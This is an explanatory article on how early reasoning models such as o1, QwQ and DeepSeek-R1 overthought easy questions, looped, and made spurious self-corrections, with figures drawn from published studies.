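# Looping, self-contradiction and false self-correction in early reasoning models

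## What were the first reasoning models, and what went wrong in them?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long stretch of working, called a chain of thought or trace, before it gives its final answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Within five months, two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, had released their own. These models did far better at competition mathematics than earlier chatbots, but they often behaved oddly on easy questions, such as by solving 2+3 a dozen times or repeating one sentence until they hit the length limit.

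### How a language model writes

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This procedure never erases tokens, so a model that has written a wrong step can only correct it by writing more.

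The rule for picking the token is called the decoding method, and Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, compare more than a dozen of them. Two matter here. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token: in the example from *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), a text that breaks off at "I start a pot of" continues with "coffee". Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *u*ᵢ, its probability at temperature *t* is

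p(i) = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, with scores 2 and 1. The first token has a 73% chance of being chosen at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5, and more than 99.99% at 0.1. Greedy decoding is the limit as the temperature falls to zero, so people also call it "temperature 0". If a model starts looping under greedy decoding, there is no random sampling to break the loop.

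Users could get older models to write out some of their reasoning by adding a line such as "Let's think step by step" to the question. Reasoning models do this unprompted because their developers trained them to with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, and training makes the text of successful attempts more probable. An outcome reward defines success by the final answer alone. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a mathematics answer from the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero earned 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 if it did not. The model earned a further reward for putting its reasoning between the right tags. Neither reward depended on whether the reasoning made sense.

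Distillation is a cheaper way to train a reasoning model. A developer trains a smaller model, the student, to predict traces written by a larger model, the teacher. This training requires no reward, only a large amount of the teacher's text, and the student learns to imitate the teacher's wording as well as its method.

### From o1-preview to the distilled models

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports scores on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students. GPT-4o, OpenAI's chat model at the time, solved 9% of the problems on a single try. The o1-preview model, released that day, solved 45%, and the full o1, not yet released, solved 74%. According to the post, reinforcement learning had taught the model to recognize and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try a different approach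 when the current one was failing.

Outsiders had little chance to see how well it did these things. OpenAI published a few sample traces and hid the rest, showing users a summary that a model had written. It wanted to be able to monitor the raw trace for signs of, say, manipulation. That meant leaving the trace free of any training to please users or comply with policy, and OpenAI did not want to show users a trace in that state. It also named competitive advantage among its reasons. (All this is history now: OpenAI has since retired o1-preview from its programming interface and marked o1 as deprecated.)

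The Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview in late November 2024. Anyone could download the model and read its full trace. The programmer Simon Willison tried it immediately and described the results in *QwQ* (2024). When he asked how many r's there are in "strawberry", the model gave a long, correct answer that ended with "Wait, but maybe I miscounted", a letter-by-letter recount, and the same total of three. It responded to an English request for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle in Chinese, and kept writing for 227 seconds.

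DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with two large models, an experiment called R1-Zero and a product called R1. To make R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which had learned only to predict text, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. R1's training began with a few thousand reasoning traces that people and other models had tidied up, then alternated reinforcement learning with further training on selected examples. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, against 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1.

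Alongside these two, DeepSeek released six distilled models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model; R1 has 671 billion). It trained existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples, about 600,000 of which involved reasoning. Even the smallest solved 28.9% of the AIME problems, three times GPT-4o's score. The small models took little compute to run, and researchers often used them to study the failures. QwQ-32B, without "Preview" in its name, is a later model that Qwen released in March 2025.

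For research, the openness of these models mattered as much as their scores. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) argue that OpenAI's secrecy about both the traces and the training had kept other researchers from studying such reasoning closely, and they call R1 the first highly capable model to give access to its trace. Besides reading the traces, researchers who download a model can run the same question a hundred times at different temperatures, or stop a trace halfway and let another model finish it. Outsiders could do none of this with o1, so most of what they could measure comes from QwQ, R1 and their distilled relatives, and only OpenAI could know whether o1's raw traces were any tidier.

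A visible trace still needs careful reading. Marjanović and colleagues call R1's traces "thoughts" without assuming any likeness to human thought. The words "I'm not sure" in a trace are part of the text the model produced, and they don't establish that the model was uncertain.

### What the developers reported

The first evidence of problems came from the developers. Qwen listed limitations of *QwQ-32B-Preview* in its model card, the documentation page that accompanies a download. The first is language mixing, or switching unexpectedly between languages. The second is "Recursive Reasoning Loops", in which the model may reason in circles and produce a long response with no conclusive answer. An earlier version of the card called this "Endless Repetition" and linked it to certain complex logical problems. When Qwen replaced that entry, it attributed the circling to the model's "attempt at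 thorough analysis". A later, shorter version of the card omits this explanation.

DeepSeek reported similar problems with R1-Zero. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper describes poor readability and language mixing, with English and Chinese sometimes in a single trace, and the model card adds "endless repetition". DeepSeek meant R1 to fix these problems, and filtered repetitive and mixed-language traces out of R1's first training examples. This only partly worked, and the card still advises users to run the R1 models at a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 to prevent endless repetition or incoherent output. The paper explains that in DeepSeek's tests, greedy decoding produced more repetition, and results that varied a good deal from one saved version of a model to the next.

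DeepSeek also acknowledges in the paper that R1 was still "overthinking" simpler questions. It had evidently anticipated this, at least partly, because its training data included deliberately short traces for sums like 1+1 and no trace for greetings such as "hello".

These admissions are credible, since a developer gains nothing by inventing faults in its own product. But they give almost no indication of how common the faults were. Neither company published a rate, and the phrases "may enter" and "instances of" could describe a fault that spoils one answer in five or one in ten thousand.

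### Five failures

Language mixing makes a trace hard to read, but it doesn't necessarily waste effort or make the answer wrong. DeepSeek reduced it by rewarding the model for keeping to one language. Failures in the reasoning itself fall into five kinds. The table illustrates them with invented examples, all using the sum 38 + 47 = 85.

| Failure | Definition | Invented illustration |
|---|---|---|
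| Overthinking | Spending many tokens after reaching a correct answer, or on a question that needs little work | "85. In columns: 85. By rounding: 85. On a number line: 85 again." |
| Spurious self-correction | Announcing a check or correction that finds no error, or that replaces a right answer with a wrong one | "85. Wait, I shouldn't have carried the 1. So it's 75." |
| Premature thought switching | Dropping an approach for another before the first has had a fair chance | "Round 38 up to 40, then… Alternatively, add the tens first… Alternatively, count up from 47…" |
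| Loop | Repeating the same text, or the same reasoning in new words, without progress | "I need to add 38 and 47. So I need to add 38 and 47. So I need to add…" |
| Self-contradiction | Giving an answer that conflicts with the model's own working | Working: "8 + 7 is 15, carry the 1, total 85." Final answer: 75. |

Some of these failures look like useful habits applied at the wrong time. OpenAI said o1 had learned to correct its mistakes and try another approach, and both help on hard problems. The recount at the end of Willison's strawberry answer is a borderline case. It fits the definition of spurious self-correction, because it found nothing, and it also counts as mild overthinking. But nobody can know in advance that a check will find nothing, and recounting ten letters once takes little effort. Checking becomes a real failure when it is repeated again and again, or when it overturns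 a right answer.

The kinds overlap in other ways too, and authors do not agree on names. Marjanović and colleagues use "rumination" for R1's habit of returning to ways of setting up the problem that it has already examined. Depending on whether the model already has its answer, that could be overthinking, a loop, or both. Premature thought switching is usually called "underthinking", though despite the names a single trace can show both underthinking and overthinking. Definitions of "looping" also vary. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as looping only if the same long string of words recurs at least 20 times. A trace that circles through the same argument in new words each time would match Qwen's description but would not meet this threshold, so two papers that report different rates of "looping" may have counted different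 things.

### An old fault comes back

Language models were getting stuck in loops long before reasoning models existed. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues had GPT-2, an OpenAI model released that year, write 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens each. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. With greedy decoding, 73.66% of the passages were repetitive, compared with 0.66% with random sampling at temperature 0.9 and 0.28% in human writing. The decoding method therefore accounted for nearly all of the difference between GPT-2 and human writing.

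They also found that each time a phrase recurs, the model assigns a higher probability to its recurring again. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, even ones picked at random. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found the same with whole sentences. In most cases, a single repetition in the preceding text was enough to raise the probability of another.

Models repeated themselves much less once developers began to use instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good responses. Shi and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 2 with its chat version and found that the chat version produced far fewer repetitions, even under greedy decoding. They suspect that the tuning data contained less repetition. That would fit with *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023), which found a strong correlation between repetition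 in a model's training data and repetition in its output.

Reasoning models brought loops back. Pipis and colleagues gave AIME problems to instruction-tuned and reasoning models under greedy decoding. In the Qwen family and Microsoft's Phi-4 family, the instruction-tuned models barely looped, while their reasoning counterparts looped heavily. The test for looping was looser for the instruction-tuned models, requiring 10 repeats instead of 20, because their responses are shorter. Shorter responses still leave less room for a loop to develop, and looping had never entirely disappeared from instruction-tuned models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct also looped, though less than the corresponding reasoning models.

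## Why did they spend hundreds of tokens on 2+3?

Early reasoning models spent hundreds of tokens on 2+3 mostly because they kept solving the sum after they had solved it. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, asked conventional and reasoning models "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" On average, the reasoning models used 1,953% more tokens than the conventional ones, about twenty times as many, to reach the same answer. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 901 tokens, although its first solution, which was correct, took only 39.

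QwQ used the other 862 tokens for twelve more solutions. It broke the addition into smaller steps, counted objects, checked the result by subtraction, solved small equations, and converted the numbers to binary and to Roman numerals. It ended by considering whether modular arithmetic or programming might change the result. Chen and colleagues added R1 when they revised the paper in early 2025. R1 produced eleven solutions in 936 tokens. It counted apples and fingers, moved along a number line, and added two oranges to three bananas.

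### How much came after the answer

To find out how typical this was, Chen and colleagues ran QwQ and R1 on three sets of mathematics problems. The easiest, ASDIV, has 2,305 elementary-school word problems. GSM8K has 1,319 grade-school problems that usually take several steps, and MATH500 has 500 high-school competition problems, graded from level 1 to level 5. The researchers defined a solution as any part of a response that explicitly contains an answer. They used another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to divide each response into solutions.

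Most responses contained two to four solutions, so the thirteen for 2+3 are an extreme case. In more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct, so the extra ones were rarely needed. On ASDIV, QwQ's first solution averaged 287 tokens, or 38.7% of the response.

Chen and colleagues turned this observation into a measure called outcome efficiency:

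ξ_O = (1/N) Σᵢ σᵢ · T̂ᵢ / Tᵢ

N is the number of problems, Tᵢ is the number of tokens in response *i*, and T̂ᵢ is the number it took to reach the first correct answer. The term σᵢ is 1 if the response contains a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For QwQ's response to 2+3, the calculation is 39/901, or 4.3%.

A second measure, process efficiency, gives credit for variety:

ξ_P = (1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ / Tᵢ

Dᵢ is the number of tokens in solutions that use a strategy new to that response, whether or not the answer is right. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o group the solutions by strategy, and QwQ's thirteen solutions fell into seven groups. Only the first solution in each group counts as useful, so the useful share of tokens is (39 + 109 + 39 + 29 + 29 + 19 + 59)/901 = 323/901, or 35.8%.

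These are the results on ASDIV, with Llama-3.3-70B as the conventional model:

| Model | Accuracy | Solutions per response | Tokens per response | Outcome efficiency | Process efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95.6% | 1.0 | 166 | 95.6% | 100% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 96.9% | 3.5 | 742 | 41.9% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1% | 4.5 | 845 | 45.9% | 64.3% |

Llama gave one solution per problem, so its outcome efficiency equals its accuracy, and it falls 4.4 points short of 100% because of wrong answers, not wasted tokens. QwQ and R1 used four and a half to five times as many tokens as Llama and gained less than two points of accuracy. The difference on 2+3 was twentyfold, so that famous example is a poor guide to typical token use. On MATH500, QwQ again used over four times as many tokens as Llama, but it solved 93.0% of the problems against Llama's 75.4%.

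Outcome efficiency relies on hindsight, because it counts every token after the first correct answer as waste, even a quick check that any careful solver would make. It also misses padding in the first solution. R1 spent 158 tokens on its first solution to 2+3, most of them on apples and on what addition means, and all 158 count as useful. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) used a related test, based on the earliest point in a trace at which the correct answer is recoverable. Reasoning models wrote far past that point, especially in mathematics.

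### More rounds on easy problems, more tokens on hard ones

The reasoning models gave more solutions to easy problems than to hard ones, but their total tokens still rose steadily with difficulty because each solution to a hard problem was much longer. On levels 1 and 2 of MATH500, QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions and R1 4.6, compared with 3.0 and 3.9 on levels 4 and 5. QwQ's solutions averaged roughly 210 tokens on the easier ASDIV and 750 on MATH500.

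The difference in solution counts is also modest, at less than one extra solution per response. The stronger finding is that much of the text came too late to help reach the correct answer. On level 1 problems, both models had an outcome efficiency below 50%.

### Easy questions outside mathematics

Developers trained these models heavily on mathematics, so re-solving might have been a habit confined to arithmetic. In April 2025 two groups published sets of trivial questions that covered other subjects too. Pu, Saxon and colleagues (2025), in *THOUGHTTERMINATOR*, wrote the 500 questions of DUMB500 by hand. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models*, built S1-Bench, which has 422 questions in English and Chinese on reasoning, knowledge, following instructions and analyzing short texts. They included a question only if four small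 conventional models answered it correctly in every one of 30 attempts.

On S1-Bench, the small models averaged 42 tokens per answer, while the 28 reasoning models averaged 578, or 13.8 times as many. R1 averaged 646, the later QwQ-32B averaged 720, and the models distilled from R1 averaged between 430 and 490. The increase was greatest for instructions with many correct answers, such as a request for any word of a certain length. The models quickly found one answer but kept trying others.

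S1-Bench also supports Chen and colleagues' explanation of where the tokens went. Total length varied widely between models, but all of them used a similar number of tokens on the first solution. The models with the longest traces wrote the most extra solutions, and those solutions grew more alike as the trace went on.

The models often began their traces by saying that the question was easy, with remarks such as "This looks like a simple problem." But 18 of the 23 models that Zhang, Nie and colleagues compared wrote longer responses after such a remark than they did on average. This may be partly because the remarks were most common on reasoning questions, which drew longer responses anyway.

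The effect of long reasoning on accuracy is less clear. R1 and QwQ-32B got every question right, but the smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 81.5%. Zhang, Nie and colleagues take results like this as evidence that long reasoning can harm accuracy on simple questions, but the distilled model had no version without reasoning to compare it with. Qwen3-1.7B, a similarly small model from Alibaba that can run with its reasoning on or off, did about equally well both ways.

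That on-off switch allows a cleaner test because everything else about the model stays the same. In *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (October 2025), Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues ran eight Qwen3 models in both modes, along with six models distilled from R1. They used greedy decoding and six datasets covering word problems, date arithmetic, logic puzzles, reading comprehension, finding a fact in a long document, and factual questions. They report that reasoning made the models five to twenty times slower on simple tasks, with little or no gain in accuracy.

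The benefit of reasoning depended heavily on the difficulty of the problem and the size of the model. On first-grade word problems, turning reasoning on increased the largest Qwen3 model's output from 47 words to 320 and its accuracy from 97.4% to 100%. On GSM8K, its output increased from 118 words to 1,022, but its accuracy rose more, from 75% to 92%. Models below about four to eight billion parameters gained more from reasoning even on simple problems.

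In this study, all but the smallest of the models distilled from R1 wrote only 55 to 65 words of reasoning on the first-grade problems, so the very long traces came mainly from Qwen3. On S1-Bench, the same distilled models had written hundreds of tokens per question. The two studies used different questions and decoding settings, and one counted words while the other counted tokens, so it isn't clear which difference matters. A single figure for how much the distilled models overthought would be misleading.

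### Questions with no answer

A model that keeps going after it has an answer might be expected to do worse when there is no answer to find. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, tested this with four sets of unanswerable questions:

- 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?"
- 300 elementary problems with mismatched stories and questions, so that a story about cookies ends by asking about pencils
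- 582 GSM8K problems with one necessary number removed
- 58 MATH500 problems with one necessary fact removed

The right response is to point out the missing information and stop, or to ask for it. GPT-4o judged whether each response did so. The table gives results for GSM8K, where Fan and colleagues could compare each damaged problem with the original.

| Model | Tokens, original problem | Tokens, number removed | Pointed out the gap |
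|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (conventional) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |

GPT-4o's responses stayed about the same length, while those of the three reasoning models in the table grew to between 2.4 and 4.4 times as long. The extra text did not help R1, which pointed out the gap about a third as often as GPT-4o. But o1 did so more often than any of the five conventional models, so reasoning models were not necessarily bad at this. The conventional models were not reliable either, and their clearest advantage on this set was that their failed responses were shorter.

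R1 did even worse on the formulas, averaging 4,757 tokens and pointing out the missing information only 6% of the time. Asked "What is the value of a?" with no other information, it wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

The traces usually contained some mention of the gap. Fan and colleagues split each trace into steps and used GPT-4o to find any doubt that the question was solvable. On the damaged GSM8K problems, 95.5% of R1's traces contained such doubt, which first appeared on average at the second step. The traces then continued with rereadings of the question and guesses about what the user might have meant. The word "alternatively" appeared 16.9 times per response, up from 1.7 on the original problems, and "wait" rose from 3.5 to 14.4. Early text expressing doubt seldom led to a final answer that expressed it. Fan and colleagues write that the models did not "dare" to abstain,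 which goes further than this evidence.

The habit also transferred easily to a conventional model. After Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on just 50 of R1's responses to the formula questions, it wrote much longer responses on GSM8K, even to the intact problems, and pointed out missing information less often.

### Right answers followed by wrong ones

The extra solutions to 2+3 were correct, but *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that extra solutions to easy puzzles were often wrong. The Apple team used four puzzles of adjustable size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. They took every complete list of moves from the traces of one model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and ran each list through a simulator to see if it worked.

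On easy puzzles, models often wrote a working list early and faulty ones afterward. In the Tower of Hanoi with one to four disks, the proportion of working lists tended to fall or fluctuate as the trace went on. On medium puzzles, faulty lists came first and working ones later.

However, the method exaggerates the decline on easy puzzles, because Shojaee and colleagues kept only the first copy of each list. If a model found a working list, confirmed it five times and then tried one faulty variation, their analysis would record an early success and a late failure but omit the five confirmations. They also prompted the model to write out the full list of moves whenever it explored a possible solution, which would have made the traces longer.

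Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied mainly to the paper's claims about hard puzzles, but one objection applies here too. In the block-stacking puzzle, the original prompt asked for the minimum sequence of moves, while the simulator accepted any sequence that worked. A model with a valid solution therefore had good reason to keep looking for a shorter one. The revised paper prints this prompt without the word "minimum". The objection does not affect the Tower of Hanoi, because that prompt never asked for the shortest solution. The finding that Claude went on to propose faulty solutions after a working one therefore still holds, but the analysis can't show how often it did so compared with repeating the right one.

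### Was the repetition useful checking?

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people also check their work, and that solving an easy problem in several ways can deepen understanding. They tested this defence of the repeated solutions by measuring how often each solution after the first used a strategy new to the response. The second solution did so much less often than the third, because the models tended to recheck the first solution by the same method and then try another. From the fourth solution onward, the proportion of new strategies averaged 11.5% lower than for the third. In QwQ's response to 2+3, the fourth solution repeats the method of the third, the fifth repeats that of the second, and the sixth and eleventh only restate that 2 plus 3 is 5.

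Later solutions can still be useful when they repeat an earlier method, because they can catch a slip. The 92% figure also leaves up to 8% of cases in which the correct answer first appeared in a later solution, and a model that always stopped after its first solution would have gotten those wrong. On ASDIV, where QwQ beat Llama by only 1.3 points, such cases could account for the whole lead.

But the models often used more tokens than a problem required. Chen and colleagues sampled ten responses from QwQ to each problem in a training set and discarded the wrong ones. The shortest correct responses averaged 1,051 tokens and the longest 2,259. Chen and colleagues then trained QwQ to produce shorter responses.

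Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues tested the value of later work more directly by cutting traces short on harder questions, such as what date falls 3,674 days after February 26, 1068. The largest Qwen3 model often found the right date early and then moved on to other candidates. When they stopped it after eight successive attempts and made it answer, it was right 63% of the time, compared with 53% when it ran to the end. Qwen3-32B and the 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 typically reached the right date late and then verified it repeatedly. Stopping Qwen3-32B after two consecutive checks cut its accuracy from 84% to 69%, while stopping it after three cut it only to 80%.

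Some of those checks were clearly worth making, because the model could easily go wrong on that task. The same reason doesn't justify the extra solutions to 2+3, where QwQ's first solution was right and six of the next twelve used a method it had already tried.

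## Did "Wait, let me check" correct anything?

These checks occasionally corrected a wrong answer, but most left the answer unchanged. In the most detailed count available, usually fewer than 2% of the checks that followed a first answer turned a wrong answer into a right one. Checks also turned some right answers wrong, so their overall effect depended partly on how often the model's first answer was right.

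### Four outcomes of a check

An answer can be right or wrong before a check, and right or wrong after it. That gives four outcomes:

| Before | After | Effect of the check | Spurious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Confirms the answer | Yes, since it finds no error, though a single confirmation may be sensible |
| Wrong | Right | Repairs the answer | No |
| Right | Wrong | Spoils the answer | Yes |
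| Wrong | Wrong | Misses the error, or swaps one wrong answer for another | Yes if it misses the error; a swap is a failed correction |

Only repairs and spoiled answers change a model's score. If *a* is the accuracy before checking, *r* the share of wrong answers that checks repair, and *s* the share of right answers that they spoil, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) · r − a · s

*REIN* (2026), which presents a method for making models reflect on a draft answer and abstain when it is unreliable, gives real values for *r* and *s*. Reflection repaired 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%). Here is what those rates would do to 1,000 answers at three levels of starting accuracy, the middle one being close to the actual figure:

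| Accuracy before checking | Repaired | Spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.9 | 4.5 | +50.4 |
| 77% | 25.2 | 6.9 | +18.3 |
| 95% | 5.5 | 8.5 | −3.0 |

The break-even accuracy before checking is r / (r + s), or about 92%. Above that, even this careful checker makes more answers wrong than it corrects, because so few are wrong to begin with.

The example assumes that the repair rate stays the same as accuracy rises, which is probably too generous. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the older GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors over three rounds of reflection, while a stronger DeepSeek model corrected only 20%. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. The paper hypothesizes that models easily catch arithmetic slips on a second look but seldom catch mistakes in how they set up the problem.

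Published repair rates also use different denominators. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) divides the number of repairs by all answers, right and wrong. By that measure, *REIN*'s repair rate would be 2.6% instead of 11.0%. A low rate calculated this way may therefore only mean that few answers needed repair.

### The "aha moment"

Before reasoning models appeared, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that language models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, such as a grader or a program that runs the model's code, and sometimes did worse after trying. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about models that can't critique their own work, but adds that training can help. It cites Snell and colleagues (2024), who trained a model to revise its answers and saw its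 performance rise steadily with more revisions before levelling off.

DeepSeek's paper highlighted a trace in which R1-Zero broke off with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment" and began to re-evaluate its steps. DeepSeek had rewarded only right answers and correct formatting, so the model seemed to have learned self-correction from reinforcement learning alone.

Other researchers soon found the same language in models without such training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek made R1-Zero, already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" when given 500 competition problems. R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) also describes a replication of R1's training in which the model showed complex self-correction but never used the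 exclamations. The wording is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is correcting anything.

*SRPO* (2025) takes the more favourable view. In its training run, checking and backtracking were rare at first and grew more frequent, which the paper interprets as the development of "self-verification". But it counted responses containing certain patterns of reflection, which doesn't show how many errors they fixed. The two views may also be compatible, since reinforcement learning could have amplified a habit that the base model already had.

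d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested whether changes of course improved answers. They trained three small Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning and had GPT-4o look for shifts in strategy in over a million traces of mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. Only 6.3% of the traces contained a shift. On mathematics, the smallest model was right in 14.4% of traces with a shift and 32.7% of those without.

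Much of that gap comes from problem difficulty, because models change course more often on problems they find hard. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces of the same problem, the difference fell from 18 points to about 8. The remaining gap doesn't prove that shifts do harm, since a model may be more likely to change course when an attempt is already going badly. The results are evidence against the idea that these shifts were usually flashes of insight. They are weaker evidence about R1 itself, because the paper gives conflicting figures for how often it shifts. The text says no more than 0.25% of traces, but one of the tables says 4.96%.

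### How often the answer changed

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) counted how checks turned out in eight reasoning models. Two were first-generation models distilled from R1, and the rest were slightly newer. Each model wrote 3,427 responses to problems from five competition mathematics sets. Another language model marked every line that contained a candidate answer, and a program graded each answer. The researchers treated everything between one candidate answer and the next as a single reflection.

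More than 90% of reflections either kept the same answer or replaced a correct answer with an equivalent one. The table shows how this affected accuracy in five of the models, averaged over the five problem sets.

| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Tokens up to first answer | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 5,061 | 894 |
| R1 distilled into Llama, 8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 6,149 | 1,259 |
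| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (updated R1) | 89.1% | 90.6% | 7,189 | 3,114 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 7,918 | 3,305 |
| Magistral Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 9,465 | 6,477 |

Reflection helped all eight models a little, raising accuracy by 1.5 to 3.5 points between the first answer and the final one, but part of this gain may be measurement error. Human annotators judged about 94% of the extractions to be correct. If the extractor mistook an intermediate number for a first answer, the model would appear to have corrected a wrong answer.

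The count also leaves out corrections that a model made before its first answer, which may be more useful. *FoE* (2026) sorts models' responses to their own errors into true corrections, fake corrections and refusals to correct. Within the first solution, 67.1% of these responses were true corrections and 32.4% were fake. In later solutions, fake corrections and refusals became dominant. So a model that says "wait" halfway through a calculation is more likely to be fixing something than one that says it after giving an answer.

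In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), researchers made models keep checking their answers to AIME problems. They removed the final answer from each finished response, added "Wait" or "Alternatively", and let the model continue, repeating this 40 times per response. In every model, the proportion of wrong answers corrected stayed below 10%.

QwQ and the smallest model distilled from R1 changed more correct answers to wrong ones than the reverse, so their accuracy fell with more checks. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter distilled models improved at first and then fluctuated. When their original answer was wrong, they kept it at least 70% of the time, whereas QwQ kept its wrong answer only 32% of the time and usually switched to another wrong one.

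### Rumination in R1

Marjanović and colleagues gave R1 a grade-school problem about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and "half that much" white fibre. R1 soon reached the right total of 3 but kept checking the wording. It confirmed that "that much" meant the blue fibre, then reread the problem and considered other meanings, including half of the total, and came back to 3 each time.

The other problem was to count the ways 8 people can sit around a table if 3 of them want to sit together. R1 first treated the three as a block and got 720, which is correct. Then it tried fixing one person's seat and got 240. It kept returning to the two approaches without finding the flaw in the second, and by its twentieth cycle of reasoning it had a third answer, 480. The checking found a discrepancy, but it also cast doubt on an answer that was already correct.

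Marjanović and colleagues measure such rumination partly by the proportion of five-word strings that repeat within a trace. The proportion rose with problem difficulty, and there was some evidence that it was higher in traces that ended in a wrong answer. But longer texts repeat more phrases, and R1's wrong traces were also longer on average, so the measure can't separate rumination from length very well.

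They suggest two reasons why very long traces tended to fail. R1 might start on the wrong path and never find a good one, or it might find the right answer and then reject it when checking. They give an example of each but don't report how common either was. Only the second is spurious self-correction. In the first, the trace is long because the model is stuck.

### Taking "Wait" out and putting it in

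This problem affects every comparison of traces that already contain checks, because models check more when they are struggling. Experiments that directly change the amount of checking avoid it. In 2025 researchers both increased and reduced checking, and the results at first seem to conflict.

*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces NoWait, a method that gives certain tokens such low scores that the model almost never picks them. The list includes "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "check" and "verify", and also ordinary words such as "but", "maybe" and "now". On three mathematics contests, NoWait shortened the responses of three large reasoning models by 13% to 31%. Accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +6 points, with more gains than losses.

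In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an instruction-tuned Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning traces from Google's Gemini to make a reasoning model, s1-32B. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, they blocked the token that ends the trace and added "Wait", a technique they call budget forcing. In their illustration, the model counts two r's in "raspberry", then recounts after "Wait" is added and finds three.

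| Change | Model | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words banned | QwQ-32B-Preview | AIME 2024 | 42.0% | 42.0% |
| Words banned | QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 68.0% |
| Words banned | Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 64.4% |
| "Wait" added twice | s1-32B | AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| "Wait" added twice | s1-32B | MATH500 | 93.0% | 93.0% |

The AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain from adding "Wait" twice was one problem. The best result with budget forcing, 56.7%, was a gain of two. The gains levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and Muennighoff and colleagues warn that blocking the end of the trace too often can send the model into a loop. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found the effect inconsistent, with s1's performance rising at the fourth "Wait" and falling at the fifth.

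The choice of word did seem to matter a little. When Muennighoff and colleagues twice prevented the model from ending its trace but added no text, accuracy on MATH500 fell to 90.2%. Adding "Hmm" kept it at 93.0%. Extra length alone therefore didn't help, and the added word may have steered the model towards checking its work instead of continuing aimlessly.

These two experiments test different things. NoWait tests whether a model needs words like "Wait", and large models trained by reinforcement learning mostly did not. This doesn't show that they had no need to check, because a model can check without those words. In a trace shown by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B used none of the banned words but still discarded a false root and tested its solution in both original equations. In the unrestricted trace, it derived essentially the same algebra five times. Budget forcing tests whether one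 more check helps a model that was about to stop, and for s1 it sometimes did. The two results are compatible if a model makes many useless checks along the way and also sometimes stops on a wrong answer.

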